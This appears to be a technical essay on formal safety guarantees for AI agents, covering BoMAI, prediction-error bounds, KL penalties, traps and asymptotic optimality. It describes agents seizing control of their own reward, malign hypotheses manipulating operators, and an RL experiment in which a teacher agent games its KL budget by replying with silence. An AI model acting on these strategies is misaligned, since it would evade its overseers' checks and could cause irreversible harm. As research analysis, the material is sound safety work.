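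Like the earlier formulas, the bound on total prediction error does not measure harm. A false prediction that a reactor is safe adds no more to the total than a false prediction about tomorrow's weather, if the mixture gave both the same probability. When an agent does harm because it has predicted the consequences accurately, it adds nothing to the total. The bound therefore limits misbehaviour only to the extent that false predictions cause it.

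The budget also leaves out off-policy predictions, because $D_t$ concerns only the observation that follows the action the agent took. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* gives a closely related bound, also equal to $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, for a predictor that receives an arbitrary sequence of inputs and predicts the response to each. If the inputs are the agent's actions, this bound applies to any sequence of actions, but it covers only predictions about the actions in that sequence. A false prediction about the red button in the earlier example therefore adds nothing to the total until somebody presses the button.

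Cohen and Hutter (2020) wrote in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that on-policy prediction error was the only quantity for which they knew of a finite performance bound in general environments. They would have preferred to bound regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. But general environments contain traps, and no agent can be sure of avoiding a trap it knows nothing about. Ebtekar and Cohen have since proved a finite-time regret bound, but it compares their agent with its mentors rather than with the best possible policy.

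Their proof uses a relative of Solomonoff's bound that seems to contain a mistake. They state that the squared total variation distances between truth and mixture add up to at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, but they measure each distance over the entire future instead of the next step. Suppose the truth and one rival hypothesis each have a weight of 1/2 and make identical predictions until step one million, when they give probability 1 to different outcomes. The whole-future distance is then 1/2 at each of the million steps, so the squares add up to 250,000, far above the stated limit of 0.69. If each distance covers only the next $n$ steps, the inequality holds with a limit $n$ times as large. The proof needs only a horizon that grows like the logarithm of time, so the correction should weaken its bound by no more than a logarithmic factor.

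### Why confidence in "never" grows so slowly

The same gap between predicting the next step and predicting the whole future appears when an agent tries to learn that something will never happen. Ebtekar and Cohen, crediting Cohen and Hutter, observe that under a universal prior, an agent's confidence that all future rewards will be non-negative can grow more slowly than any computable function.

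Suppose a certain bad event never happens in the true environment $\mu$. For every number $T$, the universal prior includes a hypothesis that copies $\mu$ until step $T$ and then predicts the event. Its program is the program for $\mu$ plus an instruction to switch at step $T$, which takes about $K(T)$ extra bits, where $K(T)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $T$. Before step $T$ no observation can distinguish this hypothesis from $\mu$, so its weight stays at $2^{-K(T)}$ times that of $\mu$, up to a constant factor.

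At step $t$, the agent's remaining doubt is therefore at least as large as the contribution of the simplest number still ahead. Write

$$m(t)=\min_{T\ge t}K(T).$$

Simple numbers keep occurring, however far one counts. For example, $10^{100}$ is far easier to describe than most ten-digit numbers, so it leaves some doubt at every step before it. $m(t)$ tends to infinity, because only finitely many numbers have programs shorter than any given length, but it grows extremely slowly.

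To see how slow, let $f$ be any computable function that never decreases and rises without limit, and let $T_n$ be the first step at which $f$ reaches $n$. A program that contains $f$ and $n$ can find $T_n$ by trying $1, 2, 3$ and so on. It needs about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$, plus smaller terms and a constant. Before $f$ reaches $n$, $T_n$ is still ahead, so $m(t)$ is at most the length of this program. Since $\log_2 n$ is far smaller than $n$ when $n$ is large, $m(t)$ eventually falls below $f(t)$ and stays there.

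For example, the function $\log_2\log_2 t$ reaches 20 at step $2^{2^{20}}$, a number with 315,653 digits. Describing that step takes about 9 bits for the number 20, plus a constant that does not depend on the step. So at every earlier step, the corresponding hypothesis keeps about 1/500 of the weight of $\mu$, times a constant factor. No agent could gather enough experience to reduce that relative weight further.

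Solomonoff's bound allows this because it counts only the doubt about whether the event will happen at the next step. A doubt spread over an immense future adds almost nothing to the total at any one step. Confidence about the near future grows much faster. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if an event never occurs in the true environment, the agent's probabilities that it will occur exactly $s$ steps ahead sum over all time to at most $s\ln(1/w_\mu)$ on average.

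The proof uses another telescoping sum. It places checkpoints $s$ steps apart and compares the mixture with an altered predictor, whose predictions between checkpoints are conditioned on the event not occurring at the next one. The altered predictor gains on the mixture in proportion to the probability the mixture gives the event. On average, it cannot predict better than the true distribution, so its expected total gain is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. There are $s$ ways to position the checkpoints, and together they cover every step, so the bound includes a factor of $s$.

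With $w_\mu=2^{-1010}$ and a horizon of 100 steps, the doubts add up to at most about 70,000. So the expected number of steps at which the agent has more than 1% doubt is at most about 7 million. Again, the theorem doesn't determine when those steps occur.

### Planning with a single model

Everything so far concerns the mixture, but BoMAI plans with its MAP model, the one with the highest current weight. Statisticians also call this way of choosing a model minimum description length (MDL), because the chosen model gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. MDL is a common approximation to the mixture, which often takes too much computation to use directly.

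The approximation can cost a great deal. In *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter show that the total expected deviation of an MDL predictor is at most

$$\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

where the mixture needs only the second term. They also show that this bound is tight up to a constant factor, even when every hypothesis on the list is just a coin with a fixed bias. The figure applies to a version of MDL that picks the best model afresh for each possible next observation and then rescales the results to add up to 1. BoMAI works more like static MDL, which picks one model and uses its predictions directly.

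A simple example shows that static MDL can also make about $1/w_\mu$ errors. Every observation is 0, and the true hypothesis and 999 rivals have almost equal weights. Rival $k$ predicts 1 at step $k$ and 0 at every other step. The weights decrease slightly from rival 1 to rival 999, and the true hypothesis has the smallest.

At step 1 the MAP model is rival 1, which predicts 1 with certainty and is wrong. Rival 2 then becomes the MAP model and is wrong at step 2. The predictor makes 999 confident errors in a row before it adopts the true model.

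The mixture meets the same rivals. It gives the false observation a probability of about 1/1,000 at step 1, 1/999 at step 2, and finally 1/2 at step 999. The total cost is

$$\ln\frac{1000}{999}+\ln\frac{999}{998}+\dots+\ln\frac{2}{1}=\ln 1000\approx 6.9,$$

which is the entire budget and no more. At nearly every step the mixture barely took the leading rival seriously, while the MAP predictor relied on it completely.

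Such cases can be avoided. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* gives mild conditions on the prior under which MDL has a small error bound for lists of biased coins. To rely on this, a designer would have to show that a comparable condition holds for a list of every computable world, where many short programs come before the true one.

This calculation gives an upper limit on $N$ for the agent with $N$ plots. Each rival hypothesis had more prior weight than $\mu$, and the weights add up to at most 1, so $N$ must be less than $1/w_\mu$. With $w_\mu=2^{-1010}$, that limit is about $10^{304}$. An agent running one episode every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than $10^{18}$. The total-error bound therefore excludes nothing that could happen in practice for a MAP planner learning a realistic world.

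### How the memory penalty enlarges the budget

BoMAI's prior raises the ceiling further because it penalises the true model, like any other, for every memory cell it uses. For a 99% probability that no memory-heavy model leads at any episode, the designer needed a penalty $\beta$ of about $10^{-303}$ per cell if the true program has a weight of $2^{-1000}$.

Suppose that it needs $10^{15}$ cells, or 125 terabytes, to represent the room and the operator during an episode. Then

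$$\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}\approx 10^{15}\times\ln 10^{303}\approx 7\times10^{17}.$$

Without the memory penalty, the program's own weight would give a budget of about 693 nats. With the penalty, each memory cell adds about 698 nats, roughly the whole budget without it. These budgets apply to a mixture. BoMAI uses a MAP model, so the relevant figure is $1/w_\mu$, a number with about $3\times10^{17}$ digits.

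The additional error that the bound allows would come from models that use little memory. A rival that uses one cell fewer than $\mu$ begins with more weight unless its program is at least 1,006 bits longer. A rival that uses ten fewer cells can have a program about 10,000 bits longer and still begin with more weight. A designer who uses $\beta$ to exclude memory-heavy models from the first episode therefore gives more initial weight to models that save memory by leaving out some detail of the room.

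A milder penalty would not help much. The budget is proportional to $\ln(1/\beta)$, so raising $\beta$ from $10^{-303}$ to $10^{-30}$ shrinks it only by a factor of ten, but makes the guarantee against memory-heavy models worthless. The budget is large almost entirely because the penalty applies to every cell, so even halving the weight for each cell leaves a budget of about $7\times10^{14}$ nats.

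The limit theorem offers no reassurance about early episodes, and a larger error budget means that the bound on total prediction error offers none either. But the larger budget does not prove that BoMAI would make more harmful errors, since many of the memory-poor models may be wrong in harmless ways.

Cohen and colleagues do prove one total bound for BoMAI. The mentor takes over in each episode with some exploration probability, and the expected sum of the squares of these probabilities is finite. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty and explores with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, so it eventually has little left to learn. Because the bound is on squares, the mentor could still return infinitely often. For instance, a probability of $1/i$ in episode $i$ would satisfy the bound, although those probabilities add up to infinity.

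### A small divergence from an imitator

Developers of language models use a KL budget for a different purpose. They train a base model to predict human text, then train it further by reinforcement learning while penalizing its KL divergence from the base model. Keeping the policy close to an imitator of humans is meant to stop it from doing things that humans would never do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this protection fails if the imitator is a good Bayesian.

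Part of the problem is that KL divergence is asymmetric. Solomonoff's bound keeps the divergence of the trusted humans from the imitator small, so the imitator rarely assigns low probability to what the humans do. The penalty keeps the divergence of the new policy from the imitator small, but neither limits the divergence of the new policy from the humans.

Suppose the humans never take a certain action and the imitator takes it with probability 0.005. The humans' divergence from the imitator is then about 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the humans, because the policy sometimes takes the action they never take.

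The main theorem concerns events that have not happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, let $U$ be the utility function that the agent maximizes, and let $v$ be any target below the best value the agent could expect. When $E$ occurs, there is a policy $\pi$ that expects more than $v$ and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\ \le\ K(E)+K(U)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d\ \text{ bits}$$

for the whole remaining lifetime. Here $\xi$ is the Bayesian imitator, $h$ is the history and $d$ is a constant.

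In the proof, Cohen and colleagues construct, for every program in the imitator's mixture, a second program that behaves identically until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy worth more than $v$ and follows it. The second program is longer by at most the number of bits on the right-hand side, which we call $\Delta$, so it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the first program's weight. Because the two programs make identical predictions until $E$ happens, the ratio of their weights is unchanged at that point.

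Across all programs, the imitator assigns a total probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to the humans now starting to maximize $U$. There is no evidence against this, because nobody has seen what the humans do after $E$. A policy that does maximize $U$ therefore diverges from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits in total. If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the total is at most about 69 nats, which averages less than 0.0001 nats per action over a million later actions.

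An agent need not use any of its KL budget before $E$. KL divergence over a lifetime telescopes in the same way as Solomonoff's sum, so the agent can imitate the base policy exactly, adding nothing to the total, until something simple and unprecedented happens. There is always such an event still to come. Cohen and colleagues use $m(t)$ from above and a 1970 result of Zvonkin and Levin to show that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Collecting more human data therefore raises the safe threshold only extremely slowly.

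They go further and describe the bound as independent of the amount of training data, apart from its effect on $K(E)$. This seems slightly too strong. The third term depends on the history's probability, which shrinks as the history gets longer. The agent can keep the term small by rounding its target. By a rough calculation, if the history contains $10^{12}$ bits of surprise, a target within 1% of the optimum adds about 60 bits plus a constant. The growth is only logarithmic, so the argument still holds, but 60 bits is already about 42 nats.

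The theorem also proves only that a suitable policy exists. It describes a dangerous agent only if the agent can find that policy and near-maximal reward requires behaviour that people would object to. Cohen and colleagues assume both, citing earlier work on reward maximizers that seize control of their own reward.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would not solve the problem. They show that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are the reward-maximizing ones, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the humans. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the base policy gives zero probability, but a Bayesian imitator with a broad prior gives zero probability to very few actions.

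To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues had the language model Mixtral-8x7B write a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained an agent to play the teacher and rewarded it for each student reply according to how positive a separate sentiment classifier scored the reply. Each episode lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

In early attempts, the researchers used the usual fixed penalty per token, but the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy or learned nothing. They therefore built the agent so that its total divergence from the base model could not exceed a limit of 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because the agent had not learned to get much reward.

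With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then gave empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5. Most of the nats were used in the first few turns, after which the base model predicted that the silence would continue. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the episode. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent could not force complete silence, but it used almost all of them moving towards it.

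A budget of 10 nats lets a policy adopt any behaviour to which the base model gives a probability of at least 1 in 22,026. With 20 nats, the threshold is about 1 in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,026 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from the human data than from the base model of that data, as the theory predicts.

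They also asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

Finally, they retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence available per token. The teacher still gave empty replies about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20, because more of the conversation took place after the switch to silence. A small divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a policy resembles its base model.

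The experiment supports part of the theory by showing an optimizer accept a one-time penalty to enter a simple pattern that the imitator then continues. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that reward-maximizing behaviour is simple because it maximizes reward, since the behaviour here was silence, which is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also not a Bayesian mixture over all programs, and a single task with one rather odd reward is weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. The conversations contained no unprecedented event for the agent to wait for, so the experiment did not test the most worrying strategy in the theory.

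## Why a single irreversible act can defeat these guarantees

Suppose a theorem limits an agent to 100 deviations over its whole life, and each one costs at most \$1,000 to put right. The total loss is then at most \$100,000, whenever the deviations happen. Now suppose instead that each deviation has a 1% chance of doing something that nobody can undo. The chance of getting through all 100 is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37 .$$

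The theorem and the number of deviations are the same in both cases. But recoverable costs add up, while chances of survival multiply. (The 37% assumes that the risks are independent. If a single hidden fact with a probability of 1% would make all the deviations fatal, and otherwise none of them is, the chance of survival is 99%.)

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal regret guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable and essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours. In their model, the payoff of each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs. An agent that takes 9,999 perfectly safe actions and one certainly fatal one has an average payoff of 0.9999 and a product of zero.

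Regret bounds often grow like the square root of the number of rounds, which most researchers consider a good result. Over a million rounds, such a bound might allow 1,000 errors. If each error has a 1% chance of being fatal, the average risk per round is 1 in 100,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all the rounds is about 1 in 23,000.

### Theorems that remain true after a disaster

An early disaster would not contradict BoMAI's theorem, which requires benign models only after some episode $i_0$. Suppose that in episode 3 BoMAI persuades the operator to start a process that kills everyone soon after the operator leaves the room. If the computer keeps running, BoMAI may learn an accurate and benign model of an empty room where nobody types anything, in which case the theorem's formula holds. If the process also destroys the computer, the theorem no longer applies, because it concerns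 an endless series of episodes run by an intact algorithm.

Cohen posted an early version of the proof for public criticism in 2019. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, worried that a malign hypothesis might come to control BoMAI. Christiano answered that the theorem allows malign hypotheses to cause trouble any finite number of times. They lose weight each time, so they must eventually stop, provided that people manage to run enough episodes without a disaster.

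Dai then asked how long BoMAI would take to become benign, but added that the answer might be only academic if a single malign episode could lead to disaster. Dai argued that we need either a guarantee that every episode is benign or a bound on the utility we could lose. The first would be an every-step guarantee, and the second would be a total-error bound that adds up harm instead of prediction error. Elsewhere in the discussion, Christiano told Cohen that asymptotic safety is easier to achieve than Cohen had suggested, if we assume that nothing goes irreversibly wrong at any finite time.

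Trial and error seems largely sufficient when an agent can recover from every mistake. If it acts on a false model, it finds out that the model is false, and it can always try again.

### Low stakes

Christiano later turned the assumption into an explicit condition. His essay *low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires, for example, that AI systems can't seize resources or corrupt their own training before people can correct them.

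The formal version concerns a system that makes $T$ decisions. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. Let $\rho$ be the most that a single output can change this utility, and let $k$ be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has learned from a given piece of data. The goal is to lose no more than

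$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$$

compared with a system that was aligned throughout.

Write $y_t$ for the system's actual output and $y_t^*$ for the aligned one. Making the actual choice at step $t$ and being aligned afterwards is the same as being aligned from step $t+1$, so $U_t(y_t)=U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. The total loss therefore telescopes, much as Solomonoff's sum did:

$$U_1(y_1^*)-U_T(y_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big].$$

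Each term includes all the later consequences of one decision, so this method counts irreversible harm, but such harm makes $\rho$ large. Suppose there are a million decisions and a million units of value at stake, $\rho$ is one unit and $k$ is 10. Leaving aside the constant factor, the bound is 10,000 units, or 1% of the total. But if one decision can destroy everything, $\rho$ is a million units and the bound is 10,000 times the value at stake, so it rules out no possible loss.

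Christiano does not prove that real systems would meet the goal. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, has a regret bound of this form when the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Neural networks' loss functions are not convex, but Christiano expects a similar bound for them on heuristic grounds. The argument also needs a good measure of the utilities, which he considers the main difficulty.

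He also doesn't think low stakes make a situation safe. If people can't understand what their AI systems are doing, things can get worse in thousands of small steps. He divides the alignment problem roughly into the low-stakes case and handling catastrophes, and he starts with the low-stakes case partly because he knows how to define it.

### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a simple situation that is not low-stakes. In one world, an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action $a$. If it ever takes action $b$, it enters a trap and receives 0 forever. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in still has to try one of them, so no algorithm can do well in both.

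A Bayesian agent that gives each of two worlds a weight of 1/2 has a total prediction error of at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If its first action is the fatal one, the observation that follows accounts for all of that error. From then on, the agent predicts perfectly but receives zero reward.

Kosoy describes two common ways in which researchers avoid this problem. Some assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and measure the agent's regret in each episode against the best it could have done given its earlier actions. An agent that fell into a trap in an earlier episode has no better option in the current one, so its regret for the current episode is zero. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for low regret of this kind in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

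Asymptotic optimality, a common standard for agents in general environments, has the same weakness. Write $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ for the reward that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, discounted for time and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ for the most that any policy could expect from there. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

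$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0$$

with probability one. Both values start from the agent's present position, so an agent in an inescapable trap meets the standard. The weak version requires only that the average of this difference over time tends to zero. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that an agent can achieve the weak version by walking into traps, because the best policy inside a trap may be very simple.

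Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that any strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, be either destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent has reached a point after which it never again has a recognizable opportunity to cause its own destruction with more than negligible probability. They call this incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world that can't destroy itself has lost much of its normal ability to act. The theorem assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever.

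The proof first shows that the agent must try every plan infinitely often if it keeps getting the chance. Suppose it tries some risky plan only seven times, although it could try it again. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the agent tries the plan an eighth time, and then gives maximal reward forever. This environment is computable, so the agent must become optimal there too. But because the agent never tries the plan an eighth time, it sees the same history in both environments and behaves the same way in both. In the second environment, it therefore keeps choosing options worth less than 1 over an option worth 1, and its value never approaches the optimum. This contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any finite number of tries.

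If each attempt at the plan has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, an agent that keeps trying is certain to be destroyed eventually. If that chance is one in a million, the agent is more likely than not to have been destroyed after about 700,000 attempts, and has a 99% chance of having been destroyed after 4.6 million.

One of the paper's authors recalls wondering, as a child, whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, although he might have been missing out on a great deal by not knowing. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out whether it could fly.

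The theorem shows that we can't make a limit guarantee safe just by asking for better performance in the limit, because to be sure of performing optimally in every possible world, an agent must take risks that no sensible person would take. The theorem does not apply to BoMAI, whose guarantees concern benign models and performance at least as good as a mentor's.

### Agents that stop exploring

The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns probability 1/2 to this step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and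 gets nothing, it becomes about 99% confident that action 1 will never give a reward. Another try is now worth at most about 0.455, so the agent takes action 0 forever and never finds out if action 1 starts giving a reward at step 101.

Here, caution costs the agent half of the reward it could have had. How cautious the agent is, and about what, depends on its prior. Leike and Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how badly this can go wrong. They choose any computable policy $\pi$ and construct a hypothesis $\nu$ in which the world behaves as the ordinary mixture $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever departs from $\pi$, it goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. They then define a new mixture

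$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts make identical predictions, so the agent's relative belief in them never changes. It gives $\nu$ a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and expects at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ if it departs from $\pi$. It therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell, and it will stick to any policy it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum.

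Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It is a legitimate universal prior and reduces prediction accuracy only slightly. The new mixture gives every hypothesis at least $\varepsilon/2$ of its old weight, so Solomonoff's bound rises by at most $\ln 200$, or 5.3 nats. Expecting hell can keep AIXI away from a real trap, but it can just as easily keep AIXI on a harmful policy.

Leike and Hutter also describe a world in which the first action alone determines whether the agent gets maximal reward forever or none at all. Whatever AIXI's first action is, there is a computable world of this kind in which that action leaves it with no reward, regardless of what it learns later.

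Most of these results depend on traps. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the process is also ergodic, it has no traps, because the agent can always get from any state to any other. The Bayes-optimal policy is then strongly asymptotically optimal, even with a dogmatic prior, provided the agent looks further and further ahead over time. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes ergodicity. Cohen and colleagues object that this assumption rules out catastrophic failure, so algorithms that rely on it may fail catastrophically in the real world.

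A proposed agent called Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor, which removes the need for reckless exploration. But its performance guarantee still holds only in the limit, where Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to them.

### Asking an advisor

Kosoy uses an advisor to obtain a finite-time bound. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent at each step either acts itself or lets an advisor act and observes the action. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it has more than some fixed probability $\epsilon$ of taking an optimal action. The advisor may otherwise be quite bad at the task.

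The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses of equal weight. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor's policy. At the start of each interval, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and works out which policy would be best if that hypothesis were true. It takes an action only if the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise it delegates. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$, since otherwise one absurd hypothesis could make it delegate forever.

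Ville's inequality explains why this protects the agent from the first step. This argument is implicit in Kosoy's construction, but the paper presents its result differently. The true hypothesis starts with a weight of $1/N$, so the probability that its weight ever falls below the threshold $\eta$ is at most $\eta N$. As long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, the agent takes only actions that the real advisor might take, and none of those destroys long-term value. The probability that the agent ever enters a trap is therefore at most $\eta N$. With 1,000 hypotheses and a threshold of one in 100,000, this is 1%.

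Kosoy's theorem also limits regret. If the agent's planning horizon is $H$ steps, meaning that its discount factor is $1-1/H$, then

$$\text{regret}=O(H^{3/4}),\qquad \text{delegations}=O(H^{1/4}).$$

This regret compares the agent with the best policy from the start, so falling into a trap counts in full. Over a horizon of $10^8$ steps, ignoring the other factors, the agent loses the equivalent of a million steps of reward, or 1%, and delegates about 100 times.

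The worst-case regret bound also includes a factor of the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2. With 1,000 hypotheses, the horizon must be about $10^{26}$ steps for the bound to fall to 1%, even if we set every other factor to one. The theorem covers only finite lists of environments with finitely many states, and the designer has to fix the horizon in advance. A universal prior over computable worlds meets none of these conditions. The bound may well be far from the best possible, since Kosoy expects that other versions could depend on different quantities.

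The guarantee depends mainly on the assumption about the advisor, because a human advisor who doesn't recognize a trap can lead the agent into it. But Plaut and colleagues show that some help of this kind is necessary. In general, any algorithm in their setting either queries the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They avoid this dilemma by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Both the regret and the rate of queries then approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

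*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on the same model. Its agent never observes whether it was close to disaster and gets all its feedback from the mentor. It follows an ordinary learning algorithm when its situation resembles relevant earlier queries, and asks for help otherwise. It aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does, so the mentor's own risk remains.

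### An agent that learns the right values

The agents discussed so far all maximize a reward, but the problem may also arise for agents that learn what people really value. Cohen's post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* supposes an agent that correctly understands what counts as evidence about the values people would endorse on reflection. Such an agent can presumably come to believe in almost any set of values, depending on what it observes, so some sequence of observations would convince it that every human would be better off dead.

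Cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in a computer's memory, and there is some positive probability that they could flip exactly the bits needed to write that sequence into the agent's memory. The probability that the agent stays safe for its whole lifetime is therefore less than one. The agent is presumably still safe in the limit, because the proportion of flipped bits settles at a low value over time, and a competent learner should be able to tolerate that.

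Cohen does not consider this a serious danger and says he would accept the risk. He asks what designers should try to prove if even an agent with a perfect understanding of evidence is safe only asymptotically. The argument shows that they cannot expect to prove safety with probability exactly one. But it does not rule out a guarantee that allows a small chance $\delta$ of failure over the agent's lifetime, because such a precise accident is extremely unlikely.

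In one reply, a commenter suggests a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound, which would state that by time $T$ the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal with probability at least $1-\delta(\varepsilon,T)$. The failure probability $\delta$ should fall as $T$ grows and as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ widens, though the commenter states the dependence on $\varepsilon$ backwards. The commenter thinks such a bound is probably available for Markov decision processes, but doubts that anything better than asymptotic optimality is possible for an agent that has to act well in general environments.

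A PAC bound would supply the deadline that BoMAI's theorem lacks. For example, it might show that, with 99% probability, the agent is within 1% of optimal by step 10,000. It would not restrict the agent's behaviour in the first 9,999 steps. If it measured optimality from the agent's current position, an agent in a trap would also satisfy it.

Another reply is to change the definition of a "safe advisor" in delegative reinforcement learning. We could judge the advisor's actions by the advisor's own beliefs, rather than requiring that the advisor avoid traps in the true environment. The resulting theorem would show that the agent achieves the best expected utility according to those beliefs, so from the advisor's point of view, building the agent would be the best available strategy.

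This requirement is more realistic, since nobody can promise never to make a fatal mistake in a world they don't fully understand, but it is also a weaker guarantee. If the advisor is wrongly confident that the red button is harmless, an agent that presses it can be optimal by the advisor's beliefs and still destroy everything. The theorem would reassure the advisor, but it would protect other people only as far as the advisor's beliefs were accurate.

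The commenters also disagree about how common traps are. One proposes assuming that a baseline policy never strays too far from the best path, measured by the time it would take to get back. Another objects that getting back is usually impossible in the real world. The first replies that most superficially reasonable actions have no irreversible consequences that matter much, so the assumption may hold approximately. Both could be right, because every action closes off some possibilities, most of them unimportant. But an agent guided by a malign hypothesis would not choose from the usual mix of superficially reasonable actions.

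### When a finite error count is enough

If the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-1010}$, Solomonoff's bound allows a mixture predictor to make errors of at least 0.1 on about 35,000 steps in expectation. If each such step costs at most \$100 and people can repair the damage completely, these errors cost at most \$3.5 million on average, which some businesses would accept.

If an error can be fatal, the same count is enough only if somebody can show that very few errors are fatal. To keep the lifetime risk from these 35,000 steps below 1%, each error's chance of being fatal must be less than about 1 in 3.5 million. A bound on prediction error can't establish this figure, which has to come from knowledge of what the agent can affect, such as the strength of its room or the judgement of its mentor.

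For a MAP planner like BoMAI, the upper bound of about $10^{304}$ errors is too high to be useful, even if each error costs only a cent. We would have to limit the total damage in other ways, such as running few episodes and capping the harm each one can do.

More generally, let $p_i$ be the probability that the $i$-th deviation is irreversible, given that none of the earlier ones was. Then

$$P(\text{no irreversible harm})=\prod_i(1-p_i)\ \ge\ 1-\sum_i p_i .$$

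The sum has to be small as well as finite, because a sum of 5 would still allow disaster to be certain. If the sum is at most 0.01, the agent has at least a 99% chance of never causing irreversible harm, however many times it deviates. A total bound like this would satisfy Dai's demand if it also covered harm the agent causes while predicting accurately, and if any remaining losses were recoverable and had their own limit.

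## The dispute over what happens before the benign model wins

Nobody has proved a bound on lifetime harm for BoMAI, so the case for its safety in early episodes depends on informal arguments. Cohen, Christiano, Dai and others debated these arguments in early 2019 under Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. They were discussing a first version of BoMAI, whose prior penalized computation time, whereas the published version penalizes memory.

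In the first version, each computation step that a model may use per episode multiplies its weight by $\beta$. This penalty had to be larger for the memory-cell model, in which an episode's reward is whatever number the computer holds later, say after a year, than for the true model. The memory-cell model needs extra computation to simulate the world beyond the episode, but the true model also has to do this before the next episode starts. To make the memory-cell model need more computation, Cohen proposed that after some episodes, chosen at random, the operator take a drug that causes amnesia before leaving the room. The true model can wait for the result of the random draw, but the memory-cell model has to output rewards before the draw, so it has to guess the result and redo part of its simulation if the guess is wrong.

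In a May 2019 revision, Cohen and colleagues estimated that wrong guesses would make a memory-cell model take extra steps equal to about 2.5% of the computation between episodes, even if it could reuse 90% of the work. Commenter Joe Collman objected that the work might not be wasted at all, because simulating the operator's later life could also help predict how the operator behaves in the room. Cohen replied that the proof only requires some of the work to be useless.

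### Cohen's case for lifetime safety

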